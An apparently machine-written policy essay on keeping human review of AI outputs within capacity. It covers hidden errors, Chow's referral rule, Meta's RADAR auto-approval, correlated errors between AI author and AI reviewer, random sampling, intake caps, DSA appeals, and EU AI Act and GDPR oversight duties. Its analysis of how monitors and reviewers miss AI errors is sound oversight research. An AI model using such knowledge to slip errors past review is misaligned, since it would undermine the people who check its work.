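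In a survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, so ignorance of its faults is not the main cause of these gaps. This general knowledge doesn't help much with a particular answer that looks right. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people recognised fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. Professional reviewers show a similar automation bias, but an ordinary user often knows less about the subject and has no duty to check.

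Skilled users report far more failures. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), the most skilled users met a failure in 64% of their conversations, and 59% of those failures were visible. For the least skilled users, the figures were 24% and 12%. This means about 38% of the most skilled users' conversations had a visible failure, compared with 3% of the least skilled users'. Some of the difference arose because skilled users took on harder tasks. Some of the difference is also circular, because the AI model that rated users' skill counted questioning and refining answers as signs of skill. Still, a company that relies on complaints will mostly hear from a small group whose problems may not be typical.

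The earlier learning curve showed that losing a random share of corrections slows improvement only moderately, but users don't overlook errors at random. Suppose a product makes 200 obvious errors and 200 plausible ones a day, and users report half of the obvious errors and 2% of the plausible ones. The company then fixes 90% of the obvious errors and none of the plausible ones.

| | Before | After |
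|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors a day | 200 | 20 |
| Plausible errors a day | 200 | 200 |
| Reports of obvious errors | 100 | 10 |
| Reports of plausible errors | 4 | 4 |
| All errors | 400 | 220 |
| All reports | 104 | 14 |

Error reports have fallen by 87%, but errors have fallen by only 45%. The company might conclude that its product is nearly finished, although most of the remaining errors are ones users can't see. These errors could be entirely fixable, but they remain because the company isn't looking for them. It can find them by paying experts to check a random sample of answers.

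### Users who move to harder tasks

When a product gets better at a task, users may stop correcting it there and give it harder tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, estimated how long an experienced person would need for the tasks that people gave OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The share of individual users who sent at least one task of an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For tasks of more than eight hours, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

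An AI model made these time estimates, and OpenAI employs or pays all of the paper's authors. The measure also rises if people use the product more, since each extra request could be a long one. But a twelvefold increase in five months is too large to dismiss.

It is less clear that individual users are attempting harder tasks. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that simple lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks on Microsoft's Bing Copilot, while gathering information and writing text became more common. In a second set of conversations, both lookups and information gathering declined. *Working with AI* (2025) attributes the growing variety of tasks on Copilot to changes in who used it, and cites an analysis in which individual users' tasks became less varied over time. The cause hardly matters for staffing, because new users with hard tasks create as much correction work as existing users who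 start attempting harder ones.

A constant number of corrections per task doesn't mean that a product has stopped improving, because users may be giving it longer tasks. If an agent makes two errors in every hour's worth of work and users give it one-hour tasks, each task needs two corrections. If it later makes one error in every two hours' worth of work and users give it four-hour tasks, each task still needs two corrections, but the user gets four times as much work from it.

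Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, makes a more general argument. A task consists of E decisions, and the agent can't predict what the person wants for a share ν (the Greek letter nu) of them. The person also spends some time per decision on checking (c_v), correcting (c_c) and dividing up the work (c_d). Total human effort is then

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E.

Better agents reduce the terms in brackets, but the person's effort stays proportional to the size of the task. If ν falls from 30% to 10% while tasks grow from 100 decisions to 1,000, the person has to settle 100 decisions instead of 30.

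Liang admits that this result is "essentially bookkeeping", since the model assumes that each decision takes a fixed amount of effort. The assumption most likely to fail is that the agent learns nothing during the task. If the agent learned the user's preferences as it worked, the number of decisions it had to ask about could grow much more slowly than the task. One general instruction can also settle many decisions at once. The argument is more convincing for the choice of goals, which people still mostly make themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

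Records of actual corrections give mixed evidence. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the rates at which users interrupted and pushed back stayed roughly stable from January to September 2026, but the share of agent-written code that programmers kept rose from 44.3% in the first release of the data to 59.4% in the second. This would be expected if harder tasks were offsetting the improvement. However, the second release covered more than three times as many projects and a different mix of agents, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

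Among Anthropic's own staff, on the other hand, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) also found that writing new code had grown from 4.1% to 8.6% of tasks on Claude, while debugging and correcting errors had fallen from 16.1% to 13.3%. Corrections can evidently fall while people attempt more. They stop falling only if the work gets harder as fast as the model gets better, and a company can prevent that by limiting what its product will accept. For example, if a scheduling assistant only books meetings, its users will eventually have no harder meetings to give it.

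### Four questions for sorting corrections

To estimate how much of its correction work will last, a company can take a random sample of corrections and ask four questions about each.

To find out whether two experts with full information would agree on the right answer, the company should have them answer separately, without seeing the product's output. If they disagree, a clearer rule might help, but more training won't.

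One way to tell the kinds of gap apart is to check whether the needed information is in the request or the product could obtain it. Software might find it in a calendar or a database, or by asking the user. If only the user has the information, the product will always have to get it from the user, however good the model is.

The company can test whether errors of this kind fall as the data or the model grows. It can compare a small and a large version of the same model, or train on a quarter, half and all of its corrections. A steady decline in errors suggests that the gap can be closed. If errors don't fall, that is weaker evidence that it can't, because the corrections may be badly labelled or the method unsuitable.

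A product can reuse a correction that would still be right for the next user with the same request. A correction that depends on one person's taste or circumstances helps only that person, and perhaps only for a while.

The table applies the questions to four cases. The answers are judgements about typical products, and a company would need to test its own.

| | Speech recognition for a rare dialect | Sarcasm in moderation | Invented legal citations | Clinical note lacking a fact the patient never mentioned |
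|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would experts agree? | Usually, if both know the dialect | Often not | Yes, on whether the case exists | Yes, once they know the fact |
| Is the information obtainable? | Yes, from the recording | The thread is, the author's intention often isn't | Yes, from a database of cases | Only if someone asks or another record has it |
| Do errors fall with data or model size? | Probably, but slowly | For the clear cases | Probably, and lookup helps more | No |
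| Would the correction suit the next user? | Yes | Only where people share the same norms | Yes | No |
| Kind of gap | Closable | Mixed | Closable | Inherent in software that only listens |

The dialect is the simplest case, although its gap may also last the longest. Hestness and colleagues found that errors fell steadily with more data in several fields, including speech recognition. But if few people speak the dialect, a company may find it cheaper to pay someone to correct the transcripts than to collect thousands of hours of speech.

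The product can look up every citation before a lawyer reads the text and delete those that don't exist, so invented citations aren't an inherent gap. Whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument is harder to check, and two good lawyers may disagree about it, so that check will probably need a person for longer.

The reason the fact is missing from the clinical note matters. If the patient mentioned taking aspirin and the software left it out, the information was in the recording and a better model could have included it. If the patient forgot to mention it, even a perfect transcript would lack it. A doctor who adds the aspirin afterwards corrects this note, but the correction gives the software no information about what the next patient takes.

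Sorting even a small sample of corrections by cause can show roughly how many will persist, even when the early trend is misleading. In the earlier example of a growing product, 5% of answers needed correcting, and inherent gaps caused a fifth of those corrections. If the company had sorted 200 corrections at the start and found 40 that were inherent, it could have estimated the inherent share at about 15% to 26%. That implies a lasting correction rate of 0.75% to 1.3% of answers, close to the true 1%. The sample has to include errors that experts found in randomly chosen answers, because users don't complain about errors they can't see.

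### Why the line moves

One objection is that this distinction is too blurry to use for planning. Next year's product may close a gap that looks inherent today, as happened with trigram models and letter counting.

This is true, and it is why the second question asks what the product can obtain. For any given information, there is a lowest possible error rate, which even a perfect model can't beat:

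error rate = lowest rate possible with that information + avoidable errors.

More data and better models reduce avoidable errors, but only new information can reduce the errors that even the best possible assistant would make. Suppose a user who asks for a meeting with David means her colleague 70% of the time and her cousin 30% of the time. With no other information, the best possible assistant always picks the colleague and is wrong 30% of the time. If it can read her email and this settles two-thirds of the requests, whichever David she means, it is wrong only 10% of the time (a third of 30%). Access to her email makes most of a previously inherent gap closable, without any improvement in the model.

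When a company calls a gap inherent, it should state which information sources it assumes the product can read, and it should sort its corrections again when the product gains a new source. The company can usually predict the next source more easily than the next model, because it decides what to connect. For example, a hospital can work out today which omissions would disappear if its note-taking software could read pharmacy records.

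Many gaps will remain a mix of kinds. The thread above a sarcastic post may show that two friends are joking. This makes some cases easy, but moderators will still disagree about the rest. A pharmacy record would list the patient's prescriptions but perhaps not the aspirin they bought over the counter. Some patients will also refuse to let the software read their records, so the doctor will still have to ask them what they take.

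## Ways to keep review within capacity

Some corrections will always need a person, and few companies can hire reviewers as fast as their products grow. A company can keep review within capacity by sending reviewers only the riskiest outputs, using software for some of the review, checking a random sample, or limiting incoming work.

### Sending people the riskiest outputs

Selective review means sending only some outputs to people, chosen by estimated risk or by the model's confidence. C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 where to draw the line. Under Chow's rule, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes it, a system should decline to decide whenever the expected cost of its answer exceeds the cost of declining. For a company with human reviewers, that means referring an answer when

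q × E > r,

where q is the chance that this answer is wrong, E is the cost of a wrong answer and r is the cost of a check. If a check costs $1.50 and a wrong answer costs $30, the company should refer every answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

This version assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share d of errors, a check saves q × d × E on average. When d is 80%, the threshold rises to 6.25%, so a company with less reliable reviewers should send them fewer answers.

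The threshold can differ between kinds of answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of the rule that lets the cost of referral vary from case to case. A hospital's assistant could refer a drug dose at a 0.1% chance of error and an appointment reminder only at 20%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the company only has to know which side of the threshold a case falls on, not the exact probability of error. With a 5% threshold, an answer is referred whether its chance of being wrong is 10% or 40%.

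Chow's rule assumes that the company can buy as much checking as the rule calls for, but a company with a fixed team has to make the best use of its reviewers' time. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a method by Pietraszek that minimises cost while keeping the share of referred cases below a set limit. If all checks take equally long and all errors cost the same, the company ranks the answers by q, and its reviewers work down the list until their time runs out. Otherwise it should rank them by q × d × E / L, the expected saving per minute of review. A chatbot's answers can't be held until the end of the day to be ranked, but the company can review those that score above the threshold that would have filled the reviewers' time on recent days.

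Suppose the 10,000 daily answers in the earlier example, 200 of them wrong, fall into three groups.

| Chance that an answer is wrong | Answers a day | Wrong answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 | 60 |
| 4% | 1,700 | 68 |
| 0.9% | 8,000 | 72 |

Five reviewers can check 600 answers a day, which covers the whole riskiest group and some of the next. If use grows tenfold, the riskiest group grows to 3,000 answers a day. The same five reviewers can still check only 600, so the other 2,400 go out unchecked, each with a one-in-five chance of being wrong. Leaving them unchecked makes sense only if a wrong answer costs less than about $9.40 (1.50 / (0.2 × 0.8)). A manager who puts the cost at $30 can use this calculation to argue for 20 more reviewers, since each check in that group would prevent an average of $4.80 in losses.

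Selective review also makes errors easier to notice. Even attentive people can miss errors when they are rare, and in the riskiest group one answer in five is wrong. But reviewers never see the 72 wrong answers in the safest group, which include the model's confident errors.

### Why ranking matters more than accuracy

Chow's rule works only as well as the estimates of q. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time and always gives its wrong answers the lowest confidence, while another is right 90% of the time but its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. With perfect reviewers, bringing errors down to 3% means checking 27% of the first model's answers and 70% of the second's, so the less accurate model needs far less human work.

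Real systems also differ in this way. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. A typical audit asks whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The system searches the patient's record, gives one of four verdicts and states its confidence. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system and the other half to test that threshold. Cases below the threshold would go to a clinician.

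No clinician actually took part. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would get 90% of the referred cases right and calculated

overall accuracy = share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases + share referred × 0.9.

Each system's overall accuracy had to be at least 76%, with 95% confidence. The table compares two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. The accuracy on accepted cases follows from the formula.

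| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| AUROC | 0.601 | 0.681 |
| Cases referred to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy on accepted cases | about 78% | about 84% |
| Estimated overall accuracy | 82.8% | 85.6% |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 would mean that confidence didn't help tell correct verdicts from wrong ones. GPT-5.4's verdicts needed a third more review than Sonnet 5's, yet about 133 wrong verdicts per 1,000 cases would still have gone unchecked, compared with 114 for Sonnet 5.

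Across all 16 systems, accuracy and AUROC had almost no correlation (−0.12), so a company that buys the most accurate model may not get one whose confidence scores reliably flag its errors. Systems also need enough distinct confidence values to set a useful review threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, and the only workable threshold sent every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus's scores separated errors from correct answers better than those of the equally accurate MiniMax M3, but it needed review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax M3, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore warn against comparing systems at a single target.

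The target is low. Few hospitals would accept audits that might be wrong almost a quarter of the time. At a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases, partly because the study assumes that reviewers get 90% right, so no amount of review can lift the total above 90%. Real reviewers might do worse, because the referred cases tend to be the difficult ones. The gap in AUROC doesn't depend on this assumption and is the more useful result. Chatrath and most of the other researchers work at Scale AI, which sells human labelling and review, so the company benefits if people believe that agents need carefully planned oversight.

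### Letting software approve low-risk changes

Meta lets software approve some code changes without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes what prompted this. In one year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. The amount of code in each human-submitted change rose by 105.9%, so the total code per developer probably about tripled. Meanwhile, the share of changes that colleagues reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

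Meta's system, RADAR, first checks whether a change is eligible. Some changes come from programs that make the same mechanical edit in many places, and Meta approves the edit once instead of reviewing every copy. Others come from an AI agent that follows standard instructions for one type of job, such as removing unused code. Each set of instructions must have a 60-day record with no production incidents and few reverts, and there is a daily limit on how many of its changes can go through. A person's change qualifies only if the author meets role and experience requirements. Code subject to financial reporting rules doesn't qualify.

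Next, a machine learning model predicts how likely the change is to cause a production incident. By default, a person's change passes only if it is among the safest 5%. The AI agent's change passes if it is among the safest 50% when the instructions have a strong record, or the safest 20% otherwise. Each part of Meta can set its own thresholds.

A language model then reads the code. It sorts the edits into safe kinds, such as reformatting or extra tests, and looks for signs of risk, such as logic errors or security holes. RADAR approves the change only if every edit fits a safe kind and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. If the model finds any sign of risk, RADAR sends the change to a person.

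Changes must also pass automatic checks, including tests. An approved AI change goes in after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author whose change passes can put it into use immediately and have a colleague review it later. If such a change meets stricter criteria, it doesn't need review.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use. Compared with other changes, RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often, and engineers reverted them a third as often.

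RADAR selects the changes that were least likely to go wrong, so these ratios don't show that it reviews better than people. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a case in which the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% include the remaining 40%, so their incident rate is about a fourteenth of the risky group's, even if both groups get the same review. RADAR generally picks from an even safer group and then filters it further. Selection alone could account for much of the fiftyfold difference.

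A fair test would send a random half of the changes that RADAR approves to human reviewers and compare the results, but Meta did not assign changes at random. Its experts did examine the incidents from RADAR-reviewed changes and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This is more relevant than either ratio, although the company's own staff made the judgement in hindsight. Meta also loosened one risk threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50% and saw no loss of safety, but Adams and colleagues don't give separate incident rates from before and after the threshold was loosened.

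RADAR is probably worth having even if selection explains the whole difference. Under Chow's rule, a change that is very unlikely to do harm does not justify the time a person would spend reviewing it. RADAR also reduces the work people have to do, whereas the developers in Newman and colleagues' survey had AI review tools but found it no easier to keep up.

Engineers learn how a program works partly by reviewing each other's changes, so the saving also leaves them with less of the knowledge they need to review the risky ones. Adams and colleagues think the trade-off is favourable at present but may become less so as RADAR handles more changes.

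### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

An AI reviewer is most useful if it catches errors that the AI author missed, but models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. This happened more often when the models came from the same developer, shared a base architecture, or were both accurate overall. One reason may be that accurate models fail mainly on hard questions, where one wrong option is especially plausible. Whatever the reason, a company that uses one model to check another risks missing the errors they share.

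A different type of reviewer may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models that grade work faster and more cheaply. Even at high effort, the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, so adding them as a second stage helped little. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement among the human graders who set the standard.

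Agreement between two models doesn't establish that they are right, because they may share an error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses a test that pairs each claim with its logical opposite. Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The test exposes some errors without an answer key, but it misses the error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

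An AI reviewer that tends to make the same errors as the model it checks can look much better in trials than it is in use. Suppose it catches 90% of the errors that testers plant, but only 40% of those the authoring model makes. Out of 1,000 real errors, it would miss 600 instead of the expected 100. A company should therefore test the reviewer on real errors from the model it will check. Where possible, it should also add checks that don't rely on a second model's judgement, such as running the code or looking up a citation in a database.

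### Checking a random sample

Random checks can reveal how many errors the other methods miss. If people check n randomly chosen answers and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 3/n. To see why, let p be the true error rate. The chance that all n answers are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If the error rate were higher than this, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be less than 5%, so the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is lower.

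If 300 checks find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 1%. At three minutes each, the checks take 15 hours, whether the product gives ten thousand answers a day or ten million. The number of wrong answers possible within that limit does depend on volume, and the table gives it for a product with a million answers a day.

| Checks with no errors | Error rate is below | Reviewer time | Wrong answers a day could be as high as |
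|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 15 hours | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 hours | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,500 hours | 100 |

A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. Small samples can also disqualify a system that seems good enough. In Chatrath and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.2 reached an estimated accuracy of 76.2%, just above the target, with people reviewing only 10.9% of cases. But it didn't qualify, because 375 test cases were too few to rule out an accuracy as low as 72.5%.

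The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every error in the sample. If they catch only a share d, the limit becomes 3/(n × d), so when reviewers catch half of the errors, 300 apparently correct answers show only that the error rate is below 2%. A company can reduce this problem by having two experts each spend half an hour on every sampled answer. That takes 300 hours of expert time for 300 answers, which is practical for an occasional audit but not for reviewing everything the AI produces.

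Reviewing a random sample of answers shows roughly how common errors are but prevents few of them. If 2% of 10,000 daily answers are wrong, a sample of 300 contains about 6 of the 200 errors, and the other 194 reach users. With a million answers a day, a sample of the same size still contains about 6 errors, but out of 20,000. Sampling helps when the company acts on the results, such as by withdrawing a faulty update or sending more answers to human reviewers. Until then, users keep receiving wrong answers.

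Random sampling works least well for finding rare, dangerous answers. Suppose a model gives one such answer in every 100,000. A product that gives a million answers a day would produce about ten of them daily, but a random daily sample of 300 would include only about one a year. To find them, a company has to search where they are likely, for example among all questions about overdoses.

To find confident errors, the company has to sample the answers that would otherwise skip review. Three hundred answers to 30 customers are weaker evidence than 300 answers to 300 customers, because errors in answers to the same customer often share a cause. Answers from last month's model are also weak evidence about a new one.

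### Limiting what comes in

When the work that needs people still takes more time than they have, an institution can accept less of it. Naito proposes a three-part design to slow the growth of the review load.

The first way is to use a score that estimates how much review a submission will need from features that software can count, such as the number of claims and pages in a patent application. The software divides each count by the median for past submissions, raises any result below 1 to 1, applies a weight to each result as an exponent, and multiplies them together. If every weight is 1, an application with twice the median number of claims, pages and references scores 8. One with ten times the median number of claims but few pages and references scores 10. Nobody has yet tested such a score against real review times.

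The second part is a cap on the reviewers' total hours, for example 100 a week, with unfinished work carried over. Naito proves that this protects the reviewers' time but doesn't keep the queue short. If 110 hours of work arrive every week, the backlog reaches 520 hours after a year, and a new submission waits more than five weeks. If demand starts level with the cap and grows by 30% a year, then after five years an institution can admit only 27% of the demand if the queue is to stay stable.

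Under the third part, a verified person must personally wait for each submission over the limit. Naito prefers a wait to a fee because a fee high enough to deter a rich company would shut out many other people. He acknowledges ethical problems, including loss of privacy, unequal burdens and slower access for people with legitimate claims.

Earlier limits have had mixed results. The European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims in 2008, and applicants filed fewer claims but kept protection just as broad. The US patent office adopted a rule in 2007 that allowed 25 claims as of right, then withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge. AI makes such limits easier to evade because a language model can rewrite a long application to fit almost any of them. In Naito's simulation, the design delays overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone, but in most runs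 it loses this advantage if its effect wears off within about six years.

arXiv, a website for preprints, already uses a simpler limit. In 2026 it began limiting each person to two submissions a month. Apache DataFusion, a public software project, adopted a similar rule after its open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account had opened 12 in under three hours. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes the project's response. Contributors who can't change the code directly may now have only three pull requests open at a time. Maintainers turn away agents that work without meaningful human oversight, and they close requests sooner when authors leave questions unanswered or paste in an agent's reply.

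The project also moved some of the work back to contributors. Automatic tests now run on contributors' own GitHub allowance, which cut waits from more than seven hours on some days to minutes. Lamb now asks for changes much more often. In one case, the author's first version changed more than 1,200 lines, and the version the project accepted changed 191.

The number of open requests is still climbing, though the rules are only weeks old. A limit per person can't cap the total while more people keep arriving, and the number of first-time contributors per month more than tripled between June and October. A limit on the total would keep the queue short but turn away newcomers who might have become maintainers. Lamb used to give every contributor careful feedback, reasoning that someone who had put real effort into a change deserved it, and believes this helped the project grow.

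### Appeals against moderation decisions

Online platforms rely partly on users to identify decisions that need review. Automated systems now make half of all moderation decisions without human control, according to heise online's *50 million times right*, which draws on figures from the European Commission. The EU's Digital Services Act gives people the right to challenge these decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them.

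The rate has since been higher. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms decided 45.3 million appeals, about 246,000 a day, and fully or partly reversed 39.1%. At three minutes per appeal, they would need about 2,050 reviewers on duty every day, which companies of this size can afford. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints and didn't disclose the outcomes.

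The reversal rate differs from the overall error rate of moderation because people mostly appeal when they think the platform was wrong. It does show that appeals pick out errors well, because a reviewer who finds an error in four of every ten cases is using time efficiently. But appeals miss errors that nobody notices or bothers to contest, such as a fraudulent advert that stays up. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that when people did contest decisions to leave suspected scams up, Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin, found rule violations in 86% of more than 1,000 cases.

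Platforms can limit the number of appeals by suspending people who repeatedly file unfounded ones. They issued 1.65 million of these suspensions in the six months that Maynard studied, 1.52 million of them on YouTube. YouTube also reversed only 9.6% of the decisions that users appealed. It may receive unusually many baseless appeals or be unusually reluctant to admit mistakes, and the figures can't show which. The company that made the original decision also decides whether an appeal is baseless.

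More people who lose their appeal to a platform are taking the dispute to an independent body. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and EconoTimes reports 43,000 for the year to September. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* that the system now rewards quantity over quality. The first draft of the EU law would have charged users a fee, refunded if they won. In a laboratory experiment with such a fee, outside appeals made platforms' decisions more accurate. The final law made the fee optional. Because users can choose between bodies, competition has driven the fee to zero, and platforms bear the costs whoever wins.

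Sullivan and colleagues draw on their work with an industry partnership that has brought platforms together on this issue, so they have reason to dislike free appeals. They call for research but offer no proof that quality has fallen. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content, so many of the free appeals had merit. A refundable fee would still discourage hopeless appeals more than strong ones, though it would also deter some people who were right but unsure of winning.

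The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, published on 30 November 2026, gives Meta four months to provide Facebook and Instagram users with more accessible ways to report content and challenge decisions. This will probably bring Meta more appeals, and it can't simply cap them the way DataFusion capped pull requests, because users have a legal right to appeal.

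## What laws and safety plans can expect of human oversight

Laws, company policies and AI safety plans often assume that a product is acceptably safe if a person can intervene. But a person can stop a given error only if they see the output, have time to check it, can tell that it is wrong, have the authority to stop it, and use that authority.

The table shows what happens to an imaginary product's wrong outputs at each of these steps. All the percentages are assumptions, and each applies only to the errors that reached that step.

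| | Small pilot | After use has grown |
|---|---|---|
| A person sees the wrong output | 100% | 60% |
| They have enough time to check it | 95% | 60% |
| They recognise that it is wrong | 80% | 60% |
| They have the authority to stop it | 100% | 100% |
| They use that authority | 95% | 90% |
| **Share of all wrong outputs stopped** | **72%** | **19%** |

No single step has collapsed, yet reviewers now stop a fifth of the errors instead of nearly three-quarters.

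The company's response to growth determines which step weakens first. Reviewers run short of time if they must approve everything, and if the company refers only some outputs to them, they never see the rest. Judgement usually weakens later, as errors become rarer and reviewers lose practice. Authority doesn't depend on volume, because a company can grant it to any number of reviewers by changing a policy. But reviewers may grow reluctant to use it, since halting a product with a million users disrupts far more people than halting a pilot.

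Authority is also the easiest of the five to write into law. As the World Economic Forum's article points out, a regulation can guarantee that a person has the power to intervene, but not that they can still recognize when they need to intervene.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider (the company that develops the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

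Making reviewers aware of the problem is a weak remedy, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most of the silent defects despite a warning about the limits of the automatic checks. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and no limit on how many outputs one person may oversee. It does require oversight to be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a regulator could object to an overloaded reviewer, but a company can't tell from the article how much work is too much for one reviewer.

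The article's most specific rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. The second check may add little if both people trust the software's match.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, reports that teams asked to document this often point to an organisational chart. Such a chart can show who has authority, but not whether they have enough time for oversight.

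None of these duties applies yet. The EU had planned to apply many of the high-risk rules from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Article 14 for years if its maker didn't change the design significantly.

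One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard so far, on quality management. A standard on human oversight is still a draft. The German standards institute, DIN, published it in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took public comments until 7 October.

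The draft has clauses on overload, how quickly people must react, systems too fast for anyone to intervene in real time, and testing for automation bias. If the final version requires companies to test their reviewers under realistic conditions, the tests will produce something close to a detection rate, which Article 14 alone doesn't require.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can confirm in a minute that a stop button works, but to find out whether people press it when they should, the inspector has to watch them handle known errors during an ordinary working day.

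### Meaningful involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as being refused a loan. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

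A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on everything, so regulators look at what the employee actually does. In 2019 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, summarised its own and its European counterparts' guidance as requiring reviewers to weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, not routinely apply it, and to have the authority and competence to go against it. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, ruling that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

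The UK has since changed its version of the law "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", in the ICO's words, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* explains that stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, so the quality of human review affects how the law classifies the decision.

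The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment tools and published its findings in March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most of the employers believed that their tools only supported decisions made by people, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that the tools were making the decisions in practice.

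In the ICO's case study, software rates each applicant red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. This is nominal review, which is formally in place but catches fewer errors than people believe. It is also hard for the company to detect, because a manager who reads only the green applications will sometimes find a weak candidate with a high score, but never a strong candidate with a low one. In the company's records, the software will therefore appear to err only by being too generous.

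The ICO expects employers either to have meaningful human involvement "in each decision about each candidate" or to treat the decisions as automated and apply the legal safeguards. Leiu (2026) notes in *Automated decision-making* that occasional spot checks are not enough under the ICO's draft guidance. Decisions that nobody reviewed are still automated, even though selective review and random sampling may be the best use of reviewers' time.

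For an employer with many applicants, admitting that its decisions are automated may be the better choice. If 5,000 people apply and a proper review takes 6 minutes, reviewing them all takes 500 hours. If the employer instead automates the rejections and 200 people contest them, reviewing those cases at half an hour each takes 100 hours, and each person gets a much closer look than a glance at a red score. But candidates who don't suspect a mistake won't contest it, so the safeguards depend heavily on how clearly the employer explains what the software did.

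### Who benefits from a person in the loop

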